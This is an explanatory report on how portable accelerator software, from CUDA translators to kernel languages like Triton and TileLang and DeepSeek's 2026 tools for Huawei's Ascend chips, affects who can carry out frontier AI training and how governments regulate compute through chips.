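# Portable accelerator software and who can run frontier AI training

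## How does training a large AI model depend on chips and the software that drives them?

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. A computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures how wrong the output is, works out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this until the model has processed trillions of fragments of text, image or code. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors are too slow for it, so developers use accelerators, which are chips built to do many such calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips.

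An accelerator needs software that turns a researcher's program into instructions for that particular chip. Developers first wrote most training software for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform of language, compiler and libraries, which works only with Nvidia's GPUs. Portable software lets the same program run on several vendors' accelerators with little rewriting. If it performs well enough for the largest training runs, more companies and countries might be able to carry them out, and governments that regulate AI through chips would have to deal with more vendors. How far that holds depends on what the software contributes to a training run.

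### From a line of Python to the chip

Researchers rarely program chips directly. They write in Python and use a framework, a library of ready-made operations for building and training models. PyTorch, which began at Meta's AI research laboratory, is the most widely used. To multiply two matrices in PyTorch, a researcher types `torch.matmul(A, B)`. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in transformers, the design behind today's language models, as Gordic notes in *Inside NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

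The Python line passes the call to PyTorch's compiled core, which is written in C++. A typical route from there to the chip can involve more than 20 intermediate function calls, according to Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026). The most important one for portability is the call to the dispatcher, which picks a backend, the part of the framework that serves one family of chips. PyTorch's *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (2026) explains the dispatcher by building a toy version, which looks for a backend that supports the operation and stops with an error if it finds none. The real dispatcher covers thousands of operations. It also handles jobs common to all chips, such as recording each step so that the framework can later calculate how to adjust the parameters. To run PyTorch programs on its hardware, a vendor has to connect a backend to the dispatcher and supply working code for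 the operations those programs use.

If the matrices are in the memory of an Nvidia GPU, the CUDA backend handles the call. *PyTorch model(x) to GPU*, an engineer's walkthrough, describes what happens next. The computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, checks that the two matrices have compatible shapes, reserves GPU memory for the result and picks an algorithm that suits their size and number format. It then calls cuBLAS, the linear-algebra library that Nvidia ships with CUDA, and cuBLAS launches a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU in many parallel threads. Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* explains that the CPU only schedules and launches the kernel.

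A matrix-multiplication kernel divides the result into tiles. In NVIDIA's tutorial example, each block of threads takes one tile, loads the matching pieces of the two inputs, multiplies them on the chip's Tensor Cores (circuits made for small matrix multiplications), adds up the partial results and writes the finished tile to memory. The mathematics is simple, but it is hard to deliver data fast enough to keep the Tensor Cores busy. The best tile size and loading order depend on the memory layout of a particular chip generation, so a kernel tuned for one chip may give the right answer on another but run at a fraction of the speed.

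A compiler also has to translate kernel code into machine instructions. Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* describes how Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, runs a chain of compilers. One turns the kernel into PTX, an intermediate language for Nvidia GPUs, and another turns the PTX into SASS, the machine code of a specific GPU architecture. For cuBLAS, Nvidia does most of this compilation before the customer installs the library. Below these layers, the driver loads the code onto the chip, manages its memory and queues the work. Every layer in this example, from the math library down to the driver, comes from Nvidia.

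Training a large model takes more than one GPU, and the GPUs exchange data through another part of the platform, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library (NCCL), which uses the fast links inside a server and the network between servers. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. At the end of each step, the GPUs add together the corrections they have computed so that every copy stays identical. Models too big for one GPU's memory need more exchanges because the developer has to divide the layers, or even single matrices, among GPUs. The Tensor Cores may sit idle during an exchange, so a slow communication library can waste much of a cluster's computing capacity even when the individual kernels are excellent.

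CUDA grew out of the work of Ian Buck, who designed a language for general computing on graphics chips as a doctoral student at Stanford. Nvidia hired him in 2004 and released CUDA in 2007. Few scientists then thought of graphics chips as computers, so Nvidia had to build an audience for the software, as McMahon recounts in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* It gave CUDA away without publishing the source code, made it run on gaming cards that many people already owned, and sent engineers to help researchers adapt their algorithms. In 2012, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of deep learning, was trained on Nvidia GPUs with CUDA. Nvidia then added libraries for neural networks, such as cuDNN. PyTorch developers still test and tune new features on CUDA first, and a standard installation comes ready for Nvidia hardware, so even researchers who have never written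 CUDA code depend on nearly two decades of other people's work in it.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, usually by predicting the next fragment of text. Post-training refines the model, for instance by showing it good answers or by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. Inference means using the finished model.

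Inference is the most forgiving of these. It needs only the forward pass, the calculation from input to output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. An operator can run many copies in separate places, and if one crashes, users lose some answers and try again.

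Pre-training requires thousands of chips to work together for months. It also needs kernels for the backward pass, which calculates each parameter's share of the error. The chips must exchange results at every step, so they can go only as fast as the slowest one. Small numerical faults that would hardly show in a chatbot's reply can build up over weeks and spoil the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the hardware failure rate at about one every 30 minutes in a run on 100,000 GPUs. The software has to detect each failure, replace the part and resume from a saved state. When this works well, little computing time is lost. While Meta trained Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, and the estimated loss was 1 per cent of utilisation. But Meta used Nvidia chips and mature software,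 and a newer stack may not recover as smoothly.

Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that post-training typically needs much less compute than pre-training. By 2025 its share had grown. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had chosen to expand post-training instead of pre-training. In much of this newer post-training, the model produces attempts at a task, which is inference, and its parameters are then updated, which is training. A chip whose software supports only inference could therefore do part of the post-training, but not the pre-training that it depends on.

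### How much compute a training run takes

Compute, in this field, means the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of the kind that accelerators perform. It can be estimated from the model's design:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Developers split the data into fragments called tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. The formula counts only active parameters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. It leaves out the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text, but it still gives good estimates. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters,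 it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ in the more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues report.

The hardware gives a separate route to the same total:

**compute delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

The European Commission (2025) sets out this formula for companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act, and accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. In one of its examples, a model took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Peak speed, the figure on the chip's data sheet, depends on the number format, with eight-bit arithmetic typically running about twice as fast as sixteen-bit. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. Language-model training usually reaches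 between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips sit idle while data moves through memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

Combining the two formulas shows how utilisation affects training time. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent utilisation of its sixteen-bit peak, that cluster would need about 68 days to deliver 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 per cent it would need 136 days, and at 60 per cent 45. Better kernels and communication account for part of the difference, but the hardware's memory speed and networking limit what any programmer can achieve.

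The largest runs are now well beyond that size. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025. In September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). In September 2026, Epoch's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

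The published record of training compute has probably fallen behind the frontier. Most leading developers keep their figures private, so Epoch often has to infer training compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For some models it publishes no number. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would put the largest runs of mid-2026 near 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and informal outside guesses for some 2026 models exceed 10²⁷.

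OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which repeats that leaked figure, also quotes an Epoch researcher's estimate that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. Only an organisation that can pay for such a cluster, power it and keep it working as a single machine can train at the frontier.

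### Why governments act on chips

Governments have few ways to influence AI development. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute differs from these in four respects. Their paper is the standard argument for compute governance, the use of chips and data centres to observe, allocate or restrict AI development.

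Large clusters are detectable. A machine with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and sites have grown since the paper appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds one can refuse others its use, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed on a data sheet. A small number of firms dominate the supply chain, from chip design to lithography machines and factories, so a rule that binds a few companies affects most of the world's supply. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues think governments could use compute to see who is developing what, steer resources and enforce prohibitions. The United States had already done something similar in October 2022, when it restricted sales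 of advanced AI chips to China.

The paper acknowledges that a satellite image of a data centre does not show what is running inside, and that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms also keep lowering the amount of compute that a given ability requires. Its authors disagree about which of the possible policies would be desirable.

Software is hard to place in this scheme. Once a compiler or a library of kernels is public, anyone can copy it, as with an algorithm, without depriving other users. But it also helps determine how much work a chip does, and chips can be counted and withheld. A regulator who knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of a training run still has to guess the utilisation. The usual unit for comparing chips, the H100-equivalent, also leaves out utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every vendor's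 accelerators into this unit by dividing their peak eight-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy and warns that real performance can differ from the specification.

Training a large AI model requires both obtaining chips and being able to use them well, two requirements that debates about chip policy often conflate. Obtaining chips depends on money, factory capacity, export licences and cloud contracts, while using them well takes kernels, compilers, a communication library and engineers who know the hardware. A developer may meet one requirement but not the other. McMahon cites an intern at a Chinese company who, in early 2025, had to train models on Huawei's Ascend 910B because other computing resources were short, and who found few answers online when something broke. Though only a single anecdote,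 it shows someone who had chips but lacked a mature platform. An engineer fluent in CUDA whose country cannot import Nvidia's best GPUs has the opposite problem.

Portable software directly affects how useful chips are, but not how many a developer has. The effect can be very large for a chip that no framework supports, because the chip contributes nothing until it has a working backend. For a chip that already trains models at 30 per cent utilisation, even an excellent software stack could perhaps double the output, which equals about five months of growth at the frontier's recent pace. Software can also widen the range of chips worth buying, and so may change who can obtain enough compute.

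## How can one program run on several vendors' chips?

A PyTorch program reaches an Nvidia GPU through a chain of layers: the framework's dispatcher, the CUDA libraries, the kernels, the PTX that Nvidia's compiler makes from them, and the driver. Another vendor can join the chain at almost any of these points. A vendor that supplies a PyTorch backend joins near the top, so the researcher's Python carries over but the vendor has to write everything underneath. Joining near the bottom, by accepting PTX, lets even finished CUDA programs carry over, along with thousands of choices that programmers made for Nvidia's hardware. Every method still requires someone to write code for the particular chip, and the methods differ mainly in who writes it and how much they have to write.

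### Translating or imitating CUDA

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is HIP, a C++ dialect whose functions have nearly the same names as CUDA's. For example, the CUDA function that reserves GPU memory is `cudaMalloc`, and HIP's version is `hipMalloc`. AMD supplies two kinds of tools that convert CUDA code to HIP automatically. The simpler one searches the text for CUDA names and replaces them, while the other parses the program first and can handle more complicated code. The developer then compiles the result for AMD's chips. PyTorch's build for AMD GPUs likewise runs a conversion script over the framework's CUDA source, and Python programs still refer to the AMD chip as `cuda`.

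The structure of the program carries over, including how it divides work among threads and when it copies data. Calls to Nvidia's libraries become calls to equivalents that AMD had to write separately, such as rocBLAS for cuBLAS and RCCL for NCCL. Programmers have to rewrite kernels that contain hand-inserted PTX instructions, a common way of controlling the Tensor Cores. They also have to check any kernel that assumes threads run in groups of 32, as on Nvidia's chips, because AMD's main data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. A kernel that adds up values across a group of 32 may compile without errors on an AMD chip and return the wrong sum.

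Other projects leave the CUDA source unchanged. SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, is a compiler that accepts the same source files and options as Nvidia's nvcc but produces machine code for AMD GPUs, even from kernels that contain PTX. It includes its own version of CUDA's basic functions and redirects math library calls to AMD's libraries. ZLUDA works from the compiled program, so it doesn't need the source code. The user puts ZLUDA's library where the program expects Nvidia's driver, and ZLUDA compiles the PTX it receives from the program for the AMD chip. It can't translate a program that ships only finished SASS machine code. The project has also depended heavily on one developer, Andrzej Janik, who lost AMD's funding in 2024 and had to rebuild much of the code after AMD objected to its publication.

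hetGPU, an academic prototype from 2025, compiles a GPU program into a vendor-neutral instruction format. A second program then translates this into code for whichever chip is present, whether from Nvidia, AMD, Intel or the start-up Tenstorrent. The hetGPU paper also describes pausing a program on one vendor's chip and resuming it on another's by saving the state of its threads in the neutral format. This is a research demonstration, far short of a training run that lasts several months.

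Nvidia's licence adds a legal difficulty, because it forbids users of the CUDA toolkit from reverse-engineering the toolkit's output to run it on other vendors' hardware. This clause applies more clearly to ZLUDA's method than to SCALE's, which starts from source code the developer wrote.

All these projects work best on chips that resemble Nvidia's. CUDA assumes many small threads that run the same program on different data, a design called SIMT. AMD's GPUs also use this design, but Google's TPUs do not. Huawei's Ascend chips long relied on SIMD, in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers. The Ascend 950 generation combines SIMT and SIMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. This should make CUDA-style code easier to adapt in the long run, but the article suggests that the new design may have slowed adoption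 in the short run because developers must extensively redesign software written for older Ascend chips.

### Open standards

The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published OpenCL at the end of 2008, a year after CUDA came out. A developer writes kernels in OpenCL's variant of C, and each vendor's driver compiles them for its own chip when the program runs. The same kernel can then run on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and produce the same result, apart from small rounding differences.

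A program that could run on several vendors' chips was not necessarily fast on all of them. A kernel that suits one chip's memory may run slowly on another. A standards committee also needs time to agree on features that a single vendor can release with its next chip. When Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, CUDA programmers could use them immediately, but OpenCL's core standard offered no common way to do so.

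SYCL, a later open standard from Khronos, lets a developer write the CPU and GPU parts of a program together in ordinary C++. Intel built its oneAPI platform on SYCL, adding libraries for linear algebra, neural networks and communication. Plug-ins from Codeplay, an Intel subsidiary, let oneAPI's compiler produce code for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. But when a oneAPI program multiplies matrices on an Nvidia GPU, it usually calls Nvidia's own library, cuBLAS, so it still relies on the chip's vendor for its fastest kernels.

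### Compilers and framework backends

A developer can specify a model's mathematics and let a compiler generate the kernels for each chip, instead of porting kernels from one chip to another. With Google's XLA compiler, a researcher writes the model in a framework such as JAX, which records the calculation as a graph of operations (multiply these matrices, add this vector, take the maximum). XLA simplifies the graph and fuses neighbouring operations so that intermediate results can stay on the chip instead of being written to memory and read back. It also chooses a memory layout and can insert the exchanges between chips once the researcher has marked how to split the large matrices. A backend for the particular chip then generates the final code.

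The graph and most of the simplifications are the same across chips, but the backend is specific to each kind of chip. Google wrote and maintains the one for TPUs. XLA's automatic choices also fall short for some demanding operations, especially attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. Developers then write a kernel by hand, which may not run on other vendors' chips.

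MLIR, a related project that began at Google, is a toolkit for building compilers. It lets compiler writers represent a program at several levels of detail, called dialects, and translate it step by step from the abstract to the concrete. Vendors who build on MLIR can share the upper levels and write only the lower ones. Model developers benefit indirectly, because a new chip's compiler takes less work to build.

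Framework backends use the dispatcher described in the previous section. Huawei's add-on for PyTorch, torch_npu, registers the Ascend chip as a device called `npu`. When a program multiplies two matrices on that device, the dispatcher sends the call to torch_npu, which calls an operator from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Exchanges between chips go through HCCL, the counterpart to NCCL. An optional module redirects a program's `torch.cuda` calls to the Ascend chip. A model built from standard PyTorch operations may need only small code changes, but if a team has written its own CUDA kernels, somebody must write Ascend versions of them.

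Huawei has to repeat some of this work for each generation of its own chips. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* list a separate package of operators for the Ascend 950.

PyTorch/XLA is the established way to run PyTorch programs on TPUs. It records a program's operations as a graph, instead of running them one by one, and passes the graph to the XLA compiler. This can be very efficient, but each change in the shape of the data may trigger a new compilation, so researchers sometimes have to restructure programs that ran well on GPUs. Google has since been developing TorchTPU, which is meant to run ordinary PyTorch programs on TPUs more directly. That would shift much of the rewriting from researchers to Google's engineers.

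### Kernel languages

Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write the custom kernels that framework backends cannot supply. They use a Python-based language to describe what happens to a tile, a rectangular block of numbers, rather than what each thread does, as in CUDA. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that the compiler arranges the memory accesses, allocates on-chip memory and synchronizes the threads. Triton also matters to people who never write a kernel, because PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code when it fuses operations.

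The Triton compiler handles each vendor's chips differently. For Nvidia's GPUs it produces PTX. For Intel's it uses a separate backend, which *Xe-Forge* (2026) describes as going through SPIR-V, an intermediate format from Khronos, and then Intel's graphics compiler. A kernel that compiles correctly for Intel's chips still needs tuning, because they differ from Nvidia's in their thread groups, registers and amounts of on-chip memory. *Xe-Forge* cites an extended version of Triton that reached more than 95 per cent of the speed of expert-written kernels on Intel GPUs, but its designers achieved this by adding further compiler levels for that hardware.

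Meta's MTIA, an accelerator the company designed for itself, is a harder case because it is not a GPU. It consists of a grid of processing elements, each with ordinary cores and several special-purpose units. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes a compiler that reuses Triton's existing parser, so it can keep up with changes to the language, but the next stage is new. For every memory access in a kernel, the compiler has to determine whether a transfer engine can move the whole block at once or a small core must fetch the numbers individually. It must also choose whether to send each calculation to a special-purpose unit or a general vector core. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) reports that some of MTIA's hardware requirements force notable deviations from standard Triton, so an existing kernel may need editing before it runs.

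Nvidia has also built on Triton. It describes a backend that sends Triton kernels through TileIR, a newer Nvidia format. The backend initially required CUDA 13.1 and a GPU from the recent Blackwell generation. A vendor can therefore support a portable language and still connect it to features that only its own chips have.

TileLang is a younger language of the same kind. It grew out of academic work in China and became open source in January 2025. It differs from Triton mainly in how much control it gives the programmer. *TileLang* (2025) separates a kernel's data flow (what it copies and multiplies) from its scheduling (how the chip overlaps and arranges those steps). The programmer can leave the scheduling to the compiler or set parts of it by hand. The compiler translates the program into the intermediate format of TVM, an older open-source compiler project, and from there into code for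 the chip.

The number of chips TileLang supports has grown quickly. Its developers announced a preview of two Huawei backends in September 2025 and support for Apple's GPUs a week later, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In June 2026, according to the project's change log, they moved code generation behind a registry of backends, which makes new ones easier to add. AMD's engineers have also adopted TileLang. *Quickly Developing Powerful Flash Attention Using TileLang on AMD Instinct MI300X GPU* (Huang and Wang, 2026) presents it as a way to write a fast attention kernel for AMD's MI300X without deep knowledge of HIP.

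### One matrix multiplication on three chips

A short kernel shows where the general part ends. The following is the core of a matrix multiplication, C = A × B, in TileLang, without the surrounding declarations:

```python
with T.Kernel(N // bN, M // bM) as (col, row):
    a = T.alloc_shared((bM, bK), "bfloat16")
    b = T.alloc_shared((bK, bN), "bfloat16")
    c = T.alloc_fragment((bM, bN), "float32")
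    T.clear(c)
    for k in T.Pipelined(K // bK, num_stages=3):
        T.copy(A[row * bM, k * bK], a)
        T.copy(B[k * bK, col * bN], b)
        T.gemm(a, b, c)
    T.copy(c, C[row * bM, col * bN])
```

The first line divides C into tiles of bM rows and bN columns and gives each tile to one core of the chip. The next three lines reserve on-chip space for a piece of A, a piece of B and the running total. The loop copies in a pair of pieces, multiplies them and adds the product to the total, until it has covered the full width of A. The last line writes the finished tile to memory. These steps are the same on any accelerator, as is the decision to multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits.

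The values of bM, bN and bK are another matter. Suppose that all three matrices measure 2,048 by 2,048 and that the programmer chooses tiles of 128 by 128 with a depth, bK, of 64. There are then 256 tiles, and each takes 32 trips through the loop. On each trip the core loads 32 KiB of data. For 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic that it gets out of every byte it loads is

**operations per byte = (bM × bN) / (bM + bN)**

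which comes to 64 for these tiles and only 32 for tiles of 64 by 64. Larger tiles put less strain on the memory, but they take up more room on the chip.

The setting `num_stages=3` lets the chip fetch data for later trips while multiplying the current pieces. This requires space for three pairs of pieces, or 96 KiB. They fit on Nvidia's H100, where a kernel can use up to 227 KiB of a core's shared memory, but not on AMD's MI300X, where a core has 64 KiB. The programmer could halve bK to 32, which reduces the requirement to 48 KiB, or use fewer stages and risk leaving the arithmetic units waiting for data.

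The number of cores also matters. If each core takes one tile at a time, an H100 with 132 cores processes 256 tiles in two rounds, with almost all its cores busy in both. An MI300X has 304 cores, so 48 of them get no tile. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel (2026) tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* has 28 matrix units, known as cube cores, so it would need ten rounds, with only four cores busy in the last. They also found that Huawei sells or tests several variants of the 950PR with different core counts, memory and cache sizes, so the best setting can differ even between chips with the same name.

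Memory layout and instructions also depend on the chip, but here the compiler hides the differences. On an H100, `T.copy` can become a single bulk transfer by a dedicated copying unit, which stores the numbers in a rearranged order so that many threads can read them without collisions. On an Ascend chip, the data passes through a series of buffers and must be arranged in small blocks before it reaches the cube core. `T.gemm` becomes a Tensor Core instruction on the H100 and a cube-core instruction on the Ascend chip. The backend's developers had to write each of these translations.

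Scheduling becomes harder when the kernel does more than multiply. If it also applies a simple function to every number in the result, the H100's threads can do that without moving the result first. On the Ascend 950PR, each cube core works alongside two vector cores that handle such functions, so the result has to move from the cube core to the vector cores, and the program must make the vector cores wait until it is ready.

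Automatic tuning helps with the numerical settings, such as tile size and stage count. A tuner compiles the kernel with many combinations of these settings, times each version on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. This costs little compared with weeks of an engineer's time, but the tuner searches only among versions the compiler can already produce. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* notes that, in practice, Triton kernels also need hand optimisation for particular workloads and do not run equally well on every GPU.

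### DeepSeek's release for Huawei's chips

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for strong AI models that anyone can download, published a set of these tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. ITHome's *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应* reproduces most of the company's notice, which says every component corresponds to one DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia's platform. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* notes that only two of the repositories were new.

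| Component | Job | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Language and compiler for writing kernels | Existing project with new Ascend support |
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Matrix multiplication | New repository |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Communication between chips | New repository |
| TileKernels | Routine vector calculations and memory operations | Existing project, updated |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention for long texts | Existing project, updated |
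| DeepSelect | Fast selection of data | Existing project, updated |

DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the Python package name and the general form of the functions in DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for Nvidia's GPUs, so a program that already calls DeepGEMM can make much the same calls on an Ascend machine. DeepEP-Ascend also has an interface that follows the Nvidia version. It is for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts sit on different chips. It sends each token's data to the chips that hold the right experts and combines the results.

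The Nvidia and Ascend versions have separate code beneath the same interface. Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) describes how DeepGEMM-Ascend handles Ascend's own instructions and data layout internally, so the user doesn't see them. The two versions also require different hardware. The original DeepGEMM needs an Nvidia GPU of the Hopper or Blackwell generation and Nvidia's toolkit, according to DeepSeek's installation instructions. DeepGEMM-Ascend needs an Ascend 950 and a recent version of CANN, and DeepEP-Ascend also needs UBMEM, a type of Huawei memory link between chips. Users of the libraries avoid a rewrite because DeepSeek, with help from Huawei's engineers, wrote a separate version for each vendor's chips.

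Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, uses the same technique. Its *DeepGEMM Compatibility Wrapper (deep-gemm)* keeps DeepGEMM's import name but passes the calls to Moore Threads' own operators. A separate, earlier project, also named *DeepEP-Ascend*, reimplemented DeepEP's communication functions for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's function names are becoming a small common standard in China, though each vendor has to supply the code that implements the functions.

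TileLang is the part of the release that could reduce this duplication. DeepSeek's notice says the company now uses it to write most of the operators for training its V4 models. The Ascend version wraps Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level kernel language, in TileLang's simpler form. According to the notice, every TileLang operator in DeepSeek's training has a high-performance counterpart on Ascend. The word "counterpart" leaves open how often the same source file serves both chips and how often an engineer wrote a second version. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, also quotes DeepSeek's hope that the work will serve as a model for other AI chips.

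Reports disagree about whether Ascend support is part of TileLang itself. TechRadar describes it as a backend in a separate repository, which had been public since September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* describes the older adapters as forerunners of new, native support for the Ascend 950, with automatic scheduling and synchronisation. ITHome's list of the released projects links to the main TileLang repository, which fits Tom's Hardware's account somewhat better. This matters because a backend in the main project is more likely to keep working when the language changes.

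DeepSeek reports that DeepGEMM-Ascend reached 99.8 per cent of theoretical peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic on an Ascend 950DT, according to Mynavi News. If the figure is correct, a well-written kernel can use nearly all of this chip's computing capacity. But the figure is the developer's own and covers favourable cases of a single operation. Utilisation over a whole training run will be far lower on any chip. TechRadar adds that the published benchmarks ran on a proof-of-concept hardware kit that is not publicly available.

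Shan and Patel, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, interpret the release as a trade. DeepSeek has models and engineers but cannot buy all the compute it needs, while Huawei makes chips and lacks a leading AI laboratory of its own to show what they can do. The two companies had already cooperated in September 2025, when DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model with kernels in both TileLang and CUDA. Huawei and two other Chinese chip makers, Cambricon and Hygon, announced support almost immediately, Tom's Hardware reported.

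DeepInfer, DeepSeek's software for running finished models, followed in October. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that it works on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and the Ascend 950, and that on 1 December DeepSeek opened the Ascend code it uses to serve its own customers. The article presents the step as a national success. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* gives DeepSeek's own figures, in which an Ascend card earns about 37 per cent as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's card at the same prices. That gap reflects differences in both hardware and software, and it concerns inference, so it doesn't measure what a training run would lose by moving between chips. It does show that results can be very unequal even when one framework officially supports both chips.

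### Open source and portable

A program can be open source without being portable across vendors' chips, or the reverse. Code is open source if its licence allows anyone to read, change and redistribute it, whichever chips it runs on. News coverage of the DeepSeek release often conflated open source with independence from Nvidia.

Open-source software can still be tied to one vendor's chips. The original DeepGEMM is open source but runs only on certain Nvidia GPUs. Much of CANN is also public, but its documentation defines Ascend C as a specialised language for Ascend processors, and publishing CANN's code does not make it run on an AMD chip. Even within Huawei's range, a developer must specify which chip a kernel is for. CATLASS, CANN's public collection of matrix-multiplication templates, has a build setting for the chip architecture, and its developers added examples for the Ascend 950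 in April 2026.

Nvidia keeps most of the CUDA platform closed, but a developer who owns a CUDA program can port it to a degree by converting it with HIP or compiling it with SCALE. XLA has an open compiler but a closed backend for TPUs.

Openness still helps portability indirectly, because outsiders can repair and extend code they can read. When DeepSeek V4 came out in 2026, Nvidia's inference software did not run it well, and engineers at SemiAnalysis fixed part of the open code and sent Nvidia the correction. AMD's platform also had trouble with the model at launch. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD has published its compiler and most of its kernels, so outsiders were free to fix that code, but no one had yet done enough.

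A release can also be only partly open. DeepInfer has a permissive licence, but DeepSeek has not published the code that balances load among machines or manages the stored context of conversations, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. DeepInfer also does not run on Nvidia's Hopper or older GPUs, according to the same report, so a framework that supports two rival vendors' chips can still exclude most of the chips one of them has sold.

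### Uniting Chinese chips, and training on a mixture of them

China has more than half a dozen designers of AI chips, and most of them have their own software. A model developer who wants to use chips from four companies may have to maintain four versions of the most difficult code. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, leads FlagOS, an open-source project that tries to provide one software stack for all these chips.

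FlagOS relies on Triton for its kernels. Its library FlagGems contains common PyTorch operations written in Triton, and its compiler FlagTree collects backends for different chips in one project. FlagScale organises training across many chips, and FlagCX handles communication between them. A vendor that adds a backend to FlagTree can compile the FlagGems operations for its chip instead of writing each from scratch, and PyTorch's dispatcher can then use them. This saves the most work for a small vendor with few programmers. Huawei has less to gain because it has the resources to write kernels by hand in Ascend C. Triton kernels in FlagOS still need tuning for each chip, as they do elsewhere.

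TileLang is another possible common layer. TechRadar describes it as an abstraction on which about six Chinese chip vendors are converging, the largest being Huawei. China may therefore end up with two shared kernel languages instead of one, which would still be far fewer than one per vendor.

Portable kernels let a developer carry out a whole training run on either Huawei's chips or Nvidia's. If a run uses both, the chips must exchange results at every step, but Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, cannot exchange data with Huawei's, HCCL. FlagCX uses the vendor's own library within each group of identical chips and provides a common path between the groups.

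Chips also differ in speed, so dividing the work equally leaves the faster ones waiting. Suppose one group of chips is three times as fast as another, and each training step uses 1,024 pieces of text. If each group receives 512, the step takes longer than if the fast group had done everything alone. If the fast group receives 768 and the slow group 256, they finish together, and the step takes a quarter less time than the fast group would need alone. The software must find such a division for real chips, which also differ in memory and network speed.

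Another way to mix chips is to give each vendor's chips different layers of the model. Data then crosses between vendors only where one group of layers ends and the next begins. Splitting a single matrix between vendors is much less attractive, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over the fast links inside a server, which are usually proprietary.

Two vendors' kernels may also add the same numbers in a different order and, because of rounding, get slightly different totals. When each group of chips holds a copy of the model, small differences in how the groups apply an update can make the copies diverge unless the software resynchronizes them.

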